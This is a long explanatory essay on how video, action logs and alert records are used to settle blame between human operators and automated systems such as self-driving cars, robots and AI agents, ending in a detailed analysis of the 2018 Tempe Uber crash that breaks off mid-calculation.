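# Recorded evidence when a human operator and an AI system can blame each other

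## How the dispute arises and what kinds of record bear on it

Many AI systems are supervised by a person whose job is to step in when the system goes wrong. For example, a driver watches a car that steers itself, or a software engineer approves the commands that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) proposes to run. When harm results, the system, the person or both may be at fault, and each side has a reason to blame the other. The driver can say that the car failed, while the company that built it can say that the driver wasn't watching. Courts, regulators and employers then turn to recorded evidence: video of the person, logs of what the system sensed and did, and the alerts and approvals that passed between the two.

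How much the person has to do depends on the type of system. Under driver assistance, the system steers and brakes, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road and must be able to take over at any time without notice. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and if it still relies on a person to take over, that person should get reasonable notice. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) draws this distinction and doubts that people can stay as alert as these systems require. In a test-track study it cites, participants in semi-automated cars turned their heads away and did other tasks, such as reading, significantly more than a control group did. Measures against distraction helped somewhat. Having nothing else to do makes it harder for the person to react quickly, which is their remaining duty.

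The problem also arises in medicine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older disasters such as Chernobyl, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not take. The blame falls on the nurse, whose job has become catching the chatbot's mistakes.

### The parties and what each stands to gain

In an invented case, a freight company runs an automated tractor in its yard, with an employee in the cab to supervise it. A visiting truck driver steps out from behind a trailer. The tractor is moving at 5 metres per second and does not brake. A warning sounds in the cab two seconds before impact, while the employee is looking at a tablet. The employee brakes too late, and the tractor breaks the visitor's leg.

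The employee is the operator, the person who supervises the system and should step in when needed. The freight company is the deployer, which puts the system to use, and the tractor's manufacturer is the developer. Each had some influence over what happened. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) notes more generally that automated driving can spread control across users, machines, manufacturers and operating organisations, which makes it harder to say who is responsible.

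How much a party gains by blaming another depends partly on how the law divides damages. Many courts apportion fault by percentage, an approach known as comparative fault. Under Florida's statute, *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026), the court in a negligence case enters judgment against each liable party only for its own percentage. If the visitor's losses are $1,000,000 and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the operator, they owe $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 respectively. Each percentage point the developer can shift to another party saves it $10,000.

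The visitor wants a defendant who can pay. Under the Florida rule, if the operator has no money, nobody else covers the $200,000 the operator owes. This may not matter in the yard, because an employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence at work. For the same reason, the freight company saves little by blaming its own employee and a good deal by blaming the tractor. A private motorist has no employer to pay the damages, so whether the car or the driver failed can decide how much the victim collects.

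A defendant in Florida may also assign fault to someone the injured person did not sue. The defendant must plead that person's fault, identify or describe them, and prove at trial that they were more likely than not at fault (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). A developer with complete logs is better placed to do this than an operator who has only a memory of the event.

The stakes are highest when the operator is also the person hurt. Under the same statute, anyone more than 50% at fault for their own harm recovers nothing. If a driver sues a carmaker and the jury finds the driver 50% at fault, the driver gets half of the damages, but at 51% the driver gets nothing. The driver cannot avoid this comparison by arguing only that a defect in the car made the injuries worse, because the jury must still consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident. An operator may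 also lose a job or face a criminal charge, and a developer may face a recall or lose permission to run its vehicles.

### What a record has to show

To sort out the yard accident, an investigator would want answers to five questions:

- Who had control at each moment, and when did it change hands?
- What could the machine's sensors detect, and what could the operator see and hear?
- What information and instructions had each received?
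- What did each do, and when?
- Did either have enough time to prevent the harm?

Evidence of who was in control comes first because legal liability can depend on it. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), Chen and Hynd of the British transport research firm TRL explain that in Great Britain, if a record confirmed that the automated system was driving, the company authorised to answer for that system would be liable rather than the person on board. A car's ordinary crash recorder, called an event data recorder, may not show who was driving. It saves a few seconds of data such as speed and braking, and *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of the field, calls it unhelpful for settling responsibility in cars that can do all the driving for a time. Those cars also need a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD, to show whether the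 person or the system was in control.

Establishing who had control rarely settles the dispute, because it also matters how much time the machine and the operator each had to act. Suppose the tractor's sensors registered a person four seconds before impact. At 5 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the tractor needs 2.5 metres to stop, so braking had to begin at least half a second before impact. The machine therefore had 3.5 seconds to act, while the operator, warned two seconds before impact, had 1.5 seconds to look up, understand and press the pedal.

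On those figures, the machine had the better chance. But the developer could reply that an operator watching the yard would have seen the visitor before any warning sounded. The operator could answer that the trailer blocked the view, or that the freight company required its staff to update the delivery schedule on the tablet. Each of these claims must be tested against a different record.

### Video, action logs and the record of exchanges

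In-cabin video, from a camera pointed at the operator, is the most direct evidence of what the person did. It shows where the eyes and hands were, and whether the operator was holding a phone. It is weaker evidence of what the person noticed or thought. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) separates a driver's state, such as drowsiness, from the indicators that a sensor can measure, such as how often the driver blinks. A person or software has to infer the state from the indicators. Attention also has to be inferred, since a person can face the road without taking in what is on it. In the yard, the footage would show the operator's eyes on the tablet, but not whether the operator was reading the schedule or a message from a friend. It would not show the visitor unless a second camera faced outwards.

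An action log is a time-stamped record of what the AI system sensed, what instructions it received, and what it decided and did. For a vehicle, that might include speed, braking, the objects the software detected and whether automation was on. For an AI agent, it is mostly text. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component: the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning traces (text in which it works through a task before acting) and its final actions, all with timestamps and identifiers for the user and session.

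Such a log also omits whatever the sensors miss. If the tractor's sensors do not detect the visitor, only another source can show that he was there. Ezell and colleagues caution that an agent's reasoning trace, which looks like a direct account of why it acted, does not always match the process that produced the action. Explanations requested from the agent afterwards are even less reliable. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) dismisses them as a "post-hoc mirage" and argues that policymakers should treat only the records that the surrounding infrastructure captured at the time as a source of truth.

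Preferring records made at the time is sound, but relying on them alone probably goes too far, because they can be incomplete too. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent working in a web browser whose log consists of screen snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

The remaining kind of record covers exchanges between the person and the machine: warnings, requests to take over, acknowledgements, approvals and overrides. It is often in the same file as the action log, but it serves a different purpose, as evidence of what each side had reason to know. It can show that the warning in the cab sounded at a particular moment and that the brake pedal moved 1.7 seconds later, but not whether the operator heard the warning straight away or understood it. It also can't show whether the operator had already had forty false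 alarms that morning, though a log of the whole shift would help with that.

Approvals raise a similar difficulty. An entry showing that an engineer clicked "approve" is poor evidence that the engineer exercised any judgement, and it may also hide how much choice they had. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system narrowed the interventions available to human overseers to six, four, two or one. A log that stored only the option each overseer picked would not show how many options they had. To be useful in a dispute, the record would have to include what was on the screen, which alternatives the person had, and how long the screen was up before the click.

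All three kinds of record also need synchronized timestamps. In the yard case, the whole argument about the operator concerns a second and a half. If the camera's clock runs one second behind the tractor's, the footage could place the glance at the tablet before the warning when it came after. A camera clock one second ahead could cause the opposite error.

### How the records reach a court

The developer usually holds the action log and the deployer often holds the video, so an operator or an injured person has to get them from an opponent. In US civil cases they do this through discovery, which the federal judiciary's glossary (U.S. Courts, *Discovery*) defines as the process by which lawyers learn about the other side's case while preparing for trial. Lawyers can request documents and other materials, send written questions, ask the opponent to admit particular facts, and question witnesses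 under oath before trial.

Discovery can only produce records that still exist. Spoliation is the legal term for losing, destroying or significantly altering evidence that a party had a duty to keep. That duty begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which can be well before anyone files one. If the freight company's cameras overwrite their footage every seven days, that is normally routine. But in the week after a visitor leaves the yard in an ambulance, the company would struggle to argue that a lawsuit was not reasonably foreseeable.

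Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since December 2015, sets the consequences of losing electronic records in US federal courts. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) explains that the rule applies only if the party that lost the information failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. In Cahill v. Dart, the court barred a party from offering testimony about what had been on a missing stretch of video.

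The severe remedies require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. With that finding, a judge may presume that the lost record was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party. Even gross negligence is not enough, and following a routine deletion policy in good faith counts against a finding of intent. A party that carelessly loses a damaging log therefore faces much milder consequences than one that destroys it on purpose, and an outsider may have trouble telling which happened. Quiet alteration is even harder to detect, so some engineers build tamper-evident records, for instance with hash chains that mathematically tie each entry to the one before.

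### Safety investigations and trials

The same video and logs may go to two kinds of inquiry with different aims. A safety investigation looks for causes so that others can prevent future accidents. A trial decides legal responsibility, which means who owes money to whom in a civil case and whether the accused committed an offence in a criminal case. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, led to both a safety investigation and a criminal case against the operator.

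The National Transportation Safety Board (2022) is the main investigator of serious transport accidents in the United States. Its rules describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties". The board looks for one or more probable causes and issues safety recommendations, but does not aim to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. It could conclude that the tractor's software, the freight company's tablet policy and the operator's glance all contributed to the accident without assigning percentages of fault, which a Florida jury would have to assign.

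The board can subpoena records, and it alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. It can also invite organisations whose products or staff were involved to join the investigation as "parties" and lend technical experts, though not lawyers or people who represent claimants or insurers. A party that withholds information can lose its place. This gives the board expertise it may not have in-house, but it treats the developer and the operator differently. The developer's engineers may help interpret the log, while the operator will normally appear as a witness with a single representative, who may be a lawyer.

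Federal law bars any part of a board report from evidence in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. In Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech, a court in Washington state struck out a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, despite the argument that its factual information was admissible (Mondaq, *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*). The bar does not cover the underlying machine data, which the parties can still seek from each other through discovery, though extra conditions apply to a vehicle's voice and video recordings. They then have to pay their own experts to interpret the data.

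## Four views of what should be recorded and who should hold it

Courts and safety investigators depend on decisions made before the accident about what to record, and there is little agreement on what those decisions should be. Accident investigators want records of both the person and the machine, with access for independent experts. Car makers and their suppliers want modest requirements and would rather keep the data themselves. Unions and data-protection bodies accept machine logs but object to filming people at work. A fourth view, based on work by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, is that accident records tend to lead people to blame whoever was closest to the machine.

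### Record both, and give independent investigators access

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. A month later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that he had overridden it by pressing hard on the accelerator, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Video captured the car travelling at more than 70 mph, but such footage can't show whether the driver or the software was responsible for the speed.

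The NTSB has asked for standard records of this kind since it investigated a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, involving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. Sumwalt (2019), then the NTSB's chairman, explained why in his US Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*. He said the event data recorders in recently crashed Teslas held nothing on whether Autopilot was engaged, so investigators had to use Tesla's proprietary data. Many other vehicles did not store such data at all, and no commercial tool let outsiders retrieve it independently. Sumwalt argued that without easy access to this data, investigators were unlikely to understand fully why a crash happened, because they could not separate the driver's actions from the system's.

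Two later crashes showed that records were still incomplete and inconsistent. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing that car's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. Neither Mach-E recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before the crash. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) draws on different evidence for each crash. For Philadelphia, investigators had one image per second from the forward camera and a still from the camera facing the driver. For San Antonio, they had data on where the driver looked in the last five seconds, but one of the car's transmitted records, which covered driving modes and hands-off alerts,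 ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. The board concluded that, without federal recording rules, critical information would remain inconsistent and out of reach for police, investigators, regulators and even car makers.

In letters in April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked the federal vehicle safety regulator to require recording in new cars with this level of automation. At a minimum, the car would have to record whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or had rejected an attempt to engage it, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults. The board closed its 2017 data recommendations as having met with "unacceptable action".

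That minimum list does not include video of the driver. The case for recording the person more directly is that a machine's indirect measures of attention can be poor. Before the Williston crash, Autopilot used the turning force on the steering wheel to measure whether the driver was engaged. But driving is mostly a visual task, as Sumwalt pointed out, and a hand on the wheel shows little about where the driver is looking.

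A record of the operator's behavior doesn't always help the developer, either. In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB found that the driver was distracted by the car's infotainment system and relied too much on the automation. It also found that Ford's monitoring software reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road, so a driver could repeatedly look away without triggering an alert. The same pattern of glances was evidence against both the driver and Ford's design.

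In *The case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka make a similar proposal for robots in general. They argue that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, because otherwise nobody will be able to investigate accidents properly. They call the device an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical to deploy a robot without one.

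*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people, such as care robots. The box stores time-stamped sensor data, the movements the software commanded, the movements the motors made, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The draft also includes a field for the robot's clock time, in case it differs from the box's.

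The draft makes most of these fields optional, though, including the one for decisions and reasons, so a manufacturer could comply and still leave out what an investigator would most want to see. Each entry ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, which would reveal accidental corruption. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so anyone able to edit an entry could also calculate a new code to match.

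*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented case to show how investigators would use such a box. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen while reaching for a high cupboard. Her care robot should call for help but doesn't, and a paramedic finds it wandering around the flat. Rose had forgotten to put on her fall-alert bracelet. From the witness evidence alone, investigators could easily conclude that she was responsible for the missed alarm.

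The black box changes that by showing that the robot had been losing its connection to the flat's central hub for a day and had been asking aloud for help with it, which Rose probably didn't understand. Its sensors were also returning bad data, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping them with disinfectant, as the housing complex required. The investigators then ask whether the outcome would have been different without each supposed cause. The bracelet sent its signal through the same hub, so wearing it would have made no difference.

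Winfield and colleagues would give this work to a team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the site, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The group has since rehearsed the process with a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). Volunteer investigators interviewed the witnesses and compared their accounts with the box's log.

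The ethical black box has had open questions from the start. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports it, but notes that researchers still had to work out what data it should record, how often, over what period, and how to keep that data private.

### Require a proportionate amount and leave it with the developer

The car industry accepts that automated vehicles need recorders. CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, helped to draft the United Nations rules on automated driving systems and welcomed their adoption in June 2026. But it is concerned about how much data the rules may require. CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* calls for proportionate requirements for the DSSAD, the recorder that shows whether the system was in control. It warns that requiring companies to keep non-essential data could inflate cloud storage costs, make vehicles more complicated and create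 severe compliance bottlenecks across the supply chain.

The type of data recorded greatly affects how much a company has to store. Suppose a company has a million cars on the road, each driven for an hour a day. Even at a modest 2 megabits per second, cabin video would take up 0.9 gigabytes per car per hour, or roughly 900 terabytes a day for the fleet. If each car instead logged 50 events a day, such as alerts and changes of control, at 100 bytes each, the fleet would produce roughly 5 gigabytes a day. The gap is much smaller if cars overwrite their video and save only the minute around a crash, so storage costs depend heavily on how long the rules require companies to keep each kind of data.

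There is also an argument against fixing requirements too early. Sumwalt reported that in 2019 the US vehicle safety regulator thought recording should stay voluntary until the industry agreed on standard data elements. The history of ordinary event data recorders gives this position some support. The regulator proposed making them compulsory in 2012 but withdrew the plan in 2019 because 99.6% of new light vehicles from the 2017 model year already had one. A mandate would have used the agency's limited resources for almost no gain. However, the federal standard for those recorders required only 15 data elements, and their wide adoption did not help investigators determine whether Autopilot was on.

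CLEPA's statement covers the quantity of data but not who should hold it. The best reason for leaving the data with the developer is that raw signals are easy to misread. In the Williston crash, Autopilot detected force on the steering wheel for only 2% of the time it was active. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel without turning it hard enough to register, but someone unfamiliar with the sensor might conclude that the driver's hands were off the wheel for the other 98%. The developer's engineers know the sensor's threshold, which software version the car was running and what each code in the log means.

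Investigators concede much of this in practice. The NTSB relied on Tesla's data to reconstruct Tesla crashes, and Winfield and colleagues want a manufacturer's engineer on every investigation team. A developer can also use the data to find and fix faults across its fleet. Detailed logs may contain trade secrets or reveal where customers have been, which is a reason to limit how many people hold copies.

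None of this requires the developer to be the only holder, because an engineer can explain a log that someone else also has. In a dispute over blame, the developer also has a conflict of interest, since it is interpreting evidence about its own product.

### Record the machine but leave the person unfilmed

Pilots' unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association have long opposed cameras in the cockpit, and unions for train crews and truck drivers have objected similarly to cameras pointed at their members. They object to filming someone for an entire career in case a few seconds of footage turn out to be useful. They don't generally object to recording what the machine did or how the person moved the controls.

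Part of the argument is about consent. An employer can ask a driver to agree to a camera, but a driver who would lose the job by refusing has little real choice. European data-protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give free consent to their employer, because of the imbalance of power. European law also limits the collection of personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, so an employer that wants video for accident investigations would need to explain why a log of the controls and alerts wouldn't be enough.

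The unions also worry about what else an employer might do with the footage. A camera installed to record crashes also records the driver eating, yawning or complaining about a manager. Aviation shows why this matters for safety as well as privacy. Winfield and colleagues explain that airlines commonly keep the information their safety teams gather away from line managers and disciplinary processes, so that staff feel able to report problems honestly. That arrangement is harder to sustain if pilots expect recordings to be used in disciplinary hearings, and a private freight yard may have no such arrangement at all.

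Finally, the unions doubt that video adds much. Winfield and colleagues note that a modern flight data recorder already captures more than 1,000 parameters, including the positions of the pilots' controls. The Katy crash gives the unions' argument some support, because the finding that contradicted the driver was about the accelerator pedal, which a vehicle can log without a camera. The San Antonio crash is a harder case for them, because the driver did nothing with the pedals or the wheel before impact. A log of the controls would show that the driver failed to react, but not whether the driver was looking at a screen.

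These objections to filming people at work do not all apply equally in other settings. A private motorist has no employer to fear, but may still not want a carmaker, an insurer or an opposing lawyer to have the footage. A care robot in someone's home raises another form of the problem, because its cameras and microphones record the person it looks after.

### Records make the nearest person easy to blame

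In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, people often blame a human operator who had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design, and Elish does not claim that the operators made no mistakes.

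One of the main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted.

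A log of only the operators' actions would make them look reckless, because it would not show that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The automated system received that information, but the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them by staying full. The plant's managers had also known about the blockages for weeks and had decided not to shut the reactor down. News coverage still focused on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

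The important detail for recorder designers is the difference between what the machine sensed and what it displayed. If investigators see only that the water level was in the system's data, they may assume the operators knew it.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots in a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The plane's angle eventually became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

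Investigators recovered the flight recorders in 2011, and their report described a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training and response. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news outlets mostly reported that the pilots had lost control of the situation. The records supported a fuller explanation than most people heard, so the problem here lay more in how others used the records than in the recorder.

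Elish gives several reasons why blame falls on the operator. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Certification has a similar effect. It does not cover how well the pilot and autopilot work together, and an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. Yet long periods of monitoring dull pilots' attention and weaken the skills they would need in an emergency.

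Whichever record comes out first may also shape public opinion about who was at fault. After the Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, American television repeatedly showed footage from the camera facing the safety driver, and within days news coverage focused on her as the cause. The federal preliminary report on the software's failures came out two months later. Anyone can understand a video of a person looking down, but specialists need months to reconstruct a software failure.

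Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed a particular series of incorrect commands, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to know that anything was wrong, apart from patients' reports of pain. Finally, the Therac-25 did not work as its designers intended, whereas Elish thinks the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 did.

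After the NTSB published its BlueCruise findings, a Ford spokesperson said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" and that alcohol impairment was a key factor, ArcaMax reported. But the NTSB had also criticised Ford's design choices, such as letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking. A system can have no defects in Ford's sense and still contribute to a crash by working as its designers intended.

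Elish writes mainly about public perceptions of blame in the United States and does not propose a rule for recorders. A few selected cases also can't show how often operators take undeserved blame, which is a question for experiments. But the argument suggests that a fair record would include what was on the screen, the operator's training and instructions, and what managers already knew. Most of that is in design documents, emails and maintenance files, which no camera or vehicle log will capture.

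### Where the views fit together and where they part

Many of these demands are compatible. The automated tractor in the freight yard could log who had control, what its sensors detected, what the cab display showed, and every movement of the pedals. Its camera software could save the direction of the operator's gaze and discard the picture. The manufacturer could keep the log and explain it, and an independent investigator could receive an identical copy, with nothing going to the operator's managers. The log would be small, and investigators could use it to answer most of their questions. Addressing Elish's concern would also require the company to disclose its policy on using tablets at work.

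Even this compromise has a drawback. Ford's monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. If such a system saved only its conclusion, the log could list a distracted driver as attentive, and nobody could check it against the picture. Keeping the picture for a short time would solve that problem but bring back the unions' objections. No technical solution removes the need to make that choice, or to choose between giving outsiders their own access and relying on the developer to cooperate.

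How to make those choices depends partly on values, such as how much privacy a worker should give up to protect strangers. It also depends on several questions of fact:

- **Do video and logs show who failed?** Investigators expect fuller records to separate the person's failures from the machine's. Elish's cases suggest that records can show what an operator did while leaving out why it seemed reasonable.
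- **Do the recorders that regulators require capture the handover?** If the small set of data required under the UN driving regulation is enough, the suppliers' case for proportionate rules is much stronger.
- **Does the holder keep the record and hand it over?** Leaving data with developers works only if they produce it when it counts against them.
- **Can an outsider tell whether somebody altered a record?** If so, it matters less who holds it.
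- **Does an AI agent's log show who acted?** These views developed around vehicles, aircraft, power plants and robots, where it is usually clear who was at the controls. An agent may act through a person's own account.
- **Is filming the operator worth its cost in privacy?** The answer depends on how often video settles something that a log of the controls and alerts could not, and on what else employers do with it.
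- **Do the records push blame towards the person?** If people judge an operator more harshly after watching a video than after reading a full account of the same events, then more recording could make the outcome less fair.

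## Whether video and logs show who failed: the Tempe crash of 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving. The operator, an Uber employee named Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Uber was both developer and deployer. The crash is a good test of whether records can separate a person's failures from a machine's, because investigators had both a detailed action log and video of the operator.

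### The two records on one timeline

The final report on the crash, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on several recorders. Uber's system logged the objects it detected, the path it predicted for each one and the actions it planned. Uber had also installed one camera facing the operator and another facing the road. The Volvo's control modules saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and the NTSB confirmed that this data matched Uber's log of the car's motion.

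Investigators could not use the Volvo's modules to confirm how Uber's software had interpreted its sensor data. For that, they relied on a data summary and a playback from Uber, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

The table below combines the action log with the in-cabin video. The times for the video are approximate.

| Seconds before impact | Action log | In-cabin video |
|---|---|---|
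| 6.0 | Car is reaching 44 mph | Operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (a laser sensor) detects an unknown object; system treats it as stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class switches between vehicle and unknown object; system expects it to stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
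| 2.6 to 2.5 | System classes her as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object is partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle is fully in the car's path; system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | System is still holding back | Operator looks up |
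| 0.2 | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | Operator is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system; car is travelling at 39 mph | Operator is looking at the road |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The log shows clearly why the machine failed. The software used an object's class and previous positions to predict its path, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet the system kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, but it never classed her as one.

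Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When avoiding a crash required harder braking than the system was allowed to use, the system waited a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her when that second began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after the second was up, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

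Braking immediately would probably have had a limited effect, because Uber capped how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that, without that cap, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. With the cap, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. The more important failure came in the preceding four seconds, when the system had detected her but could not predict her path.

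Even a detailed log takes time to interpret. In the NTSB's preliminary report, as described in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, the system classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. The final report starts with a vehicle and adds that the system repeatedly switched between classifications, which turned out to be the main reason it failed to predict her path.

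The in-cabin video is just as damaging to the operator. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent nearly 11 of them (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In about the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

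The police report said the operator last looked up 0.5 seconds before the crash, according to Sperling (2018), in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*, while the NTSB put it at about one second. Neither interval would have given her time to stop.

### What was on the phone

The camera showed which direction the operator was looking but not what she was looking at. The footage shows that before the drive she took a phone out of a backpack and put it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. The NTSB calls it "a cell phone" in its description of the footage but identifies it as her personal phone in its analysis.

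Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) recounts that police also sent search warrants to several video services, and that Hulu reported the operator's personal phone had been streaming the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. That period covers the entire drive on public roads, but a streaming record can't establish whether anyone was watching.

Vasquez first told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. She said that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet that Uber used to communicate with its operators. The tablet's log showed no alerts near the time of the crash and no touches in the 19 minutes before it. The log can't rule out that she was looking at the route displayed on the tablet, but the video showed her looking lower than the tablet.

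Her lawyers later gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, which was on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, she may have been listening to the show but was not watching it when she looked down.

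The two accounts disagree about where both phones were, which makes each less believable. But the later one is harder to disprove, because a phone on the knee would also draw the eyes down and to the right. Which account is true matters for blame, because someone watching television has abandoned the job, while someone reading company messages may be doing what the employer expects, even if it is equally dangerous. A camera showing the operator's lap and the console would probably have settled the question.

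### Why the road looked darker on video

The forward-facing camera's footage can mislead viewers about whether a driver could have stopped in time. Herzberg appears out of the darkness only about two seconds before impact, starting with her white shoes, which makes the crash look unavoidable for any driver.

Tempe's police chief at the time, Sylvia Moir, initially took a similar view, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the software was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". About three months later, her department called the crash "entirely avoidable" in a published analysis.

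The NTSB thought the footage was unlikely to match what the operator could have seen, because of the night-time conditions and the camera's resolution and lens quality. Its investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found visibility considerably better than in the video. They also checked for obstructions and found that the operator would have had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact.

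Four days after the crash, police ran a test under the same lighting. One officer, in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, stood at points along Herzberg's likely path. A second officer drove the crashed SUV towards the first and could see her from 637 feet away. This test probably overstates what a driver would have noticed, since the second officer was travelling at 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian. Visual Expert, a website that analyses the crash in detail, calls the police tests misguided. But the investigators' observations and the sight-line check also suggest that the video understates how visible Herzberg was.

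### How much time an attentive driver had

A calculation shows how much depends on the footage. Suppose the car is travelling at 44 mph (19.67 metres per second), and an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

- During the reaction time, the car covers 19.67 × 1.5 = 29.5 metres.
- While braking, it covers 19.67² ÷ (2 × 7) = 27.6 metres.
- The total is 57.1 metres, which the car would cover in 2.9 seconds at its original speed.

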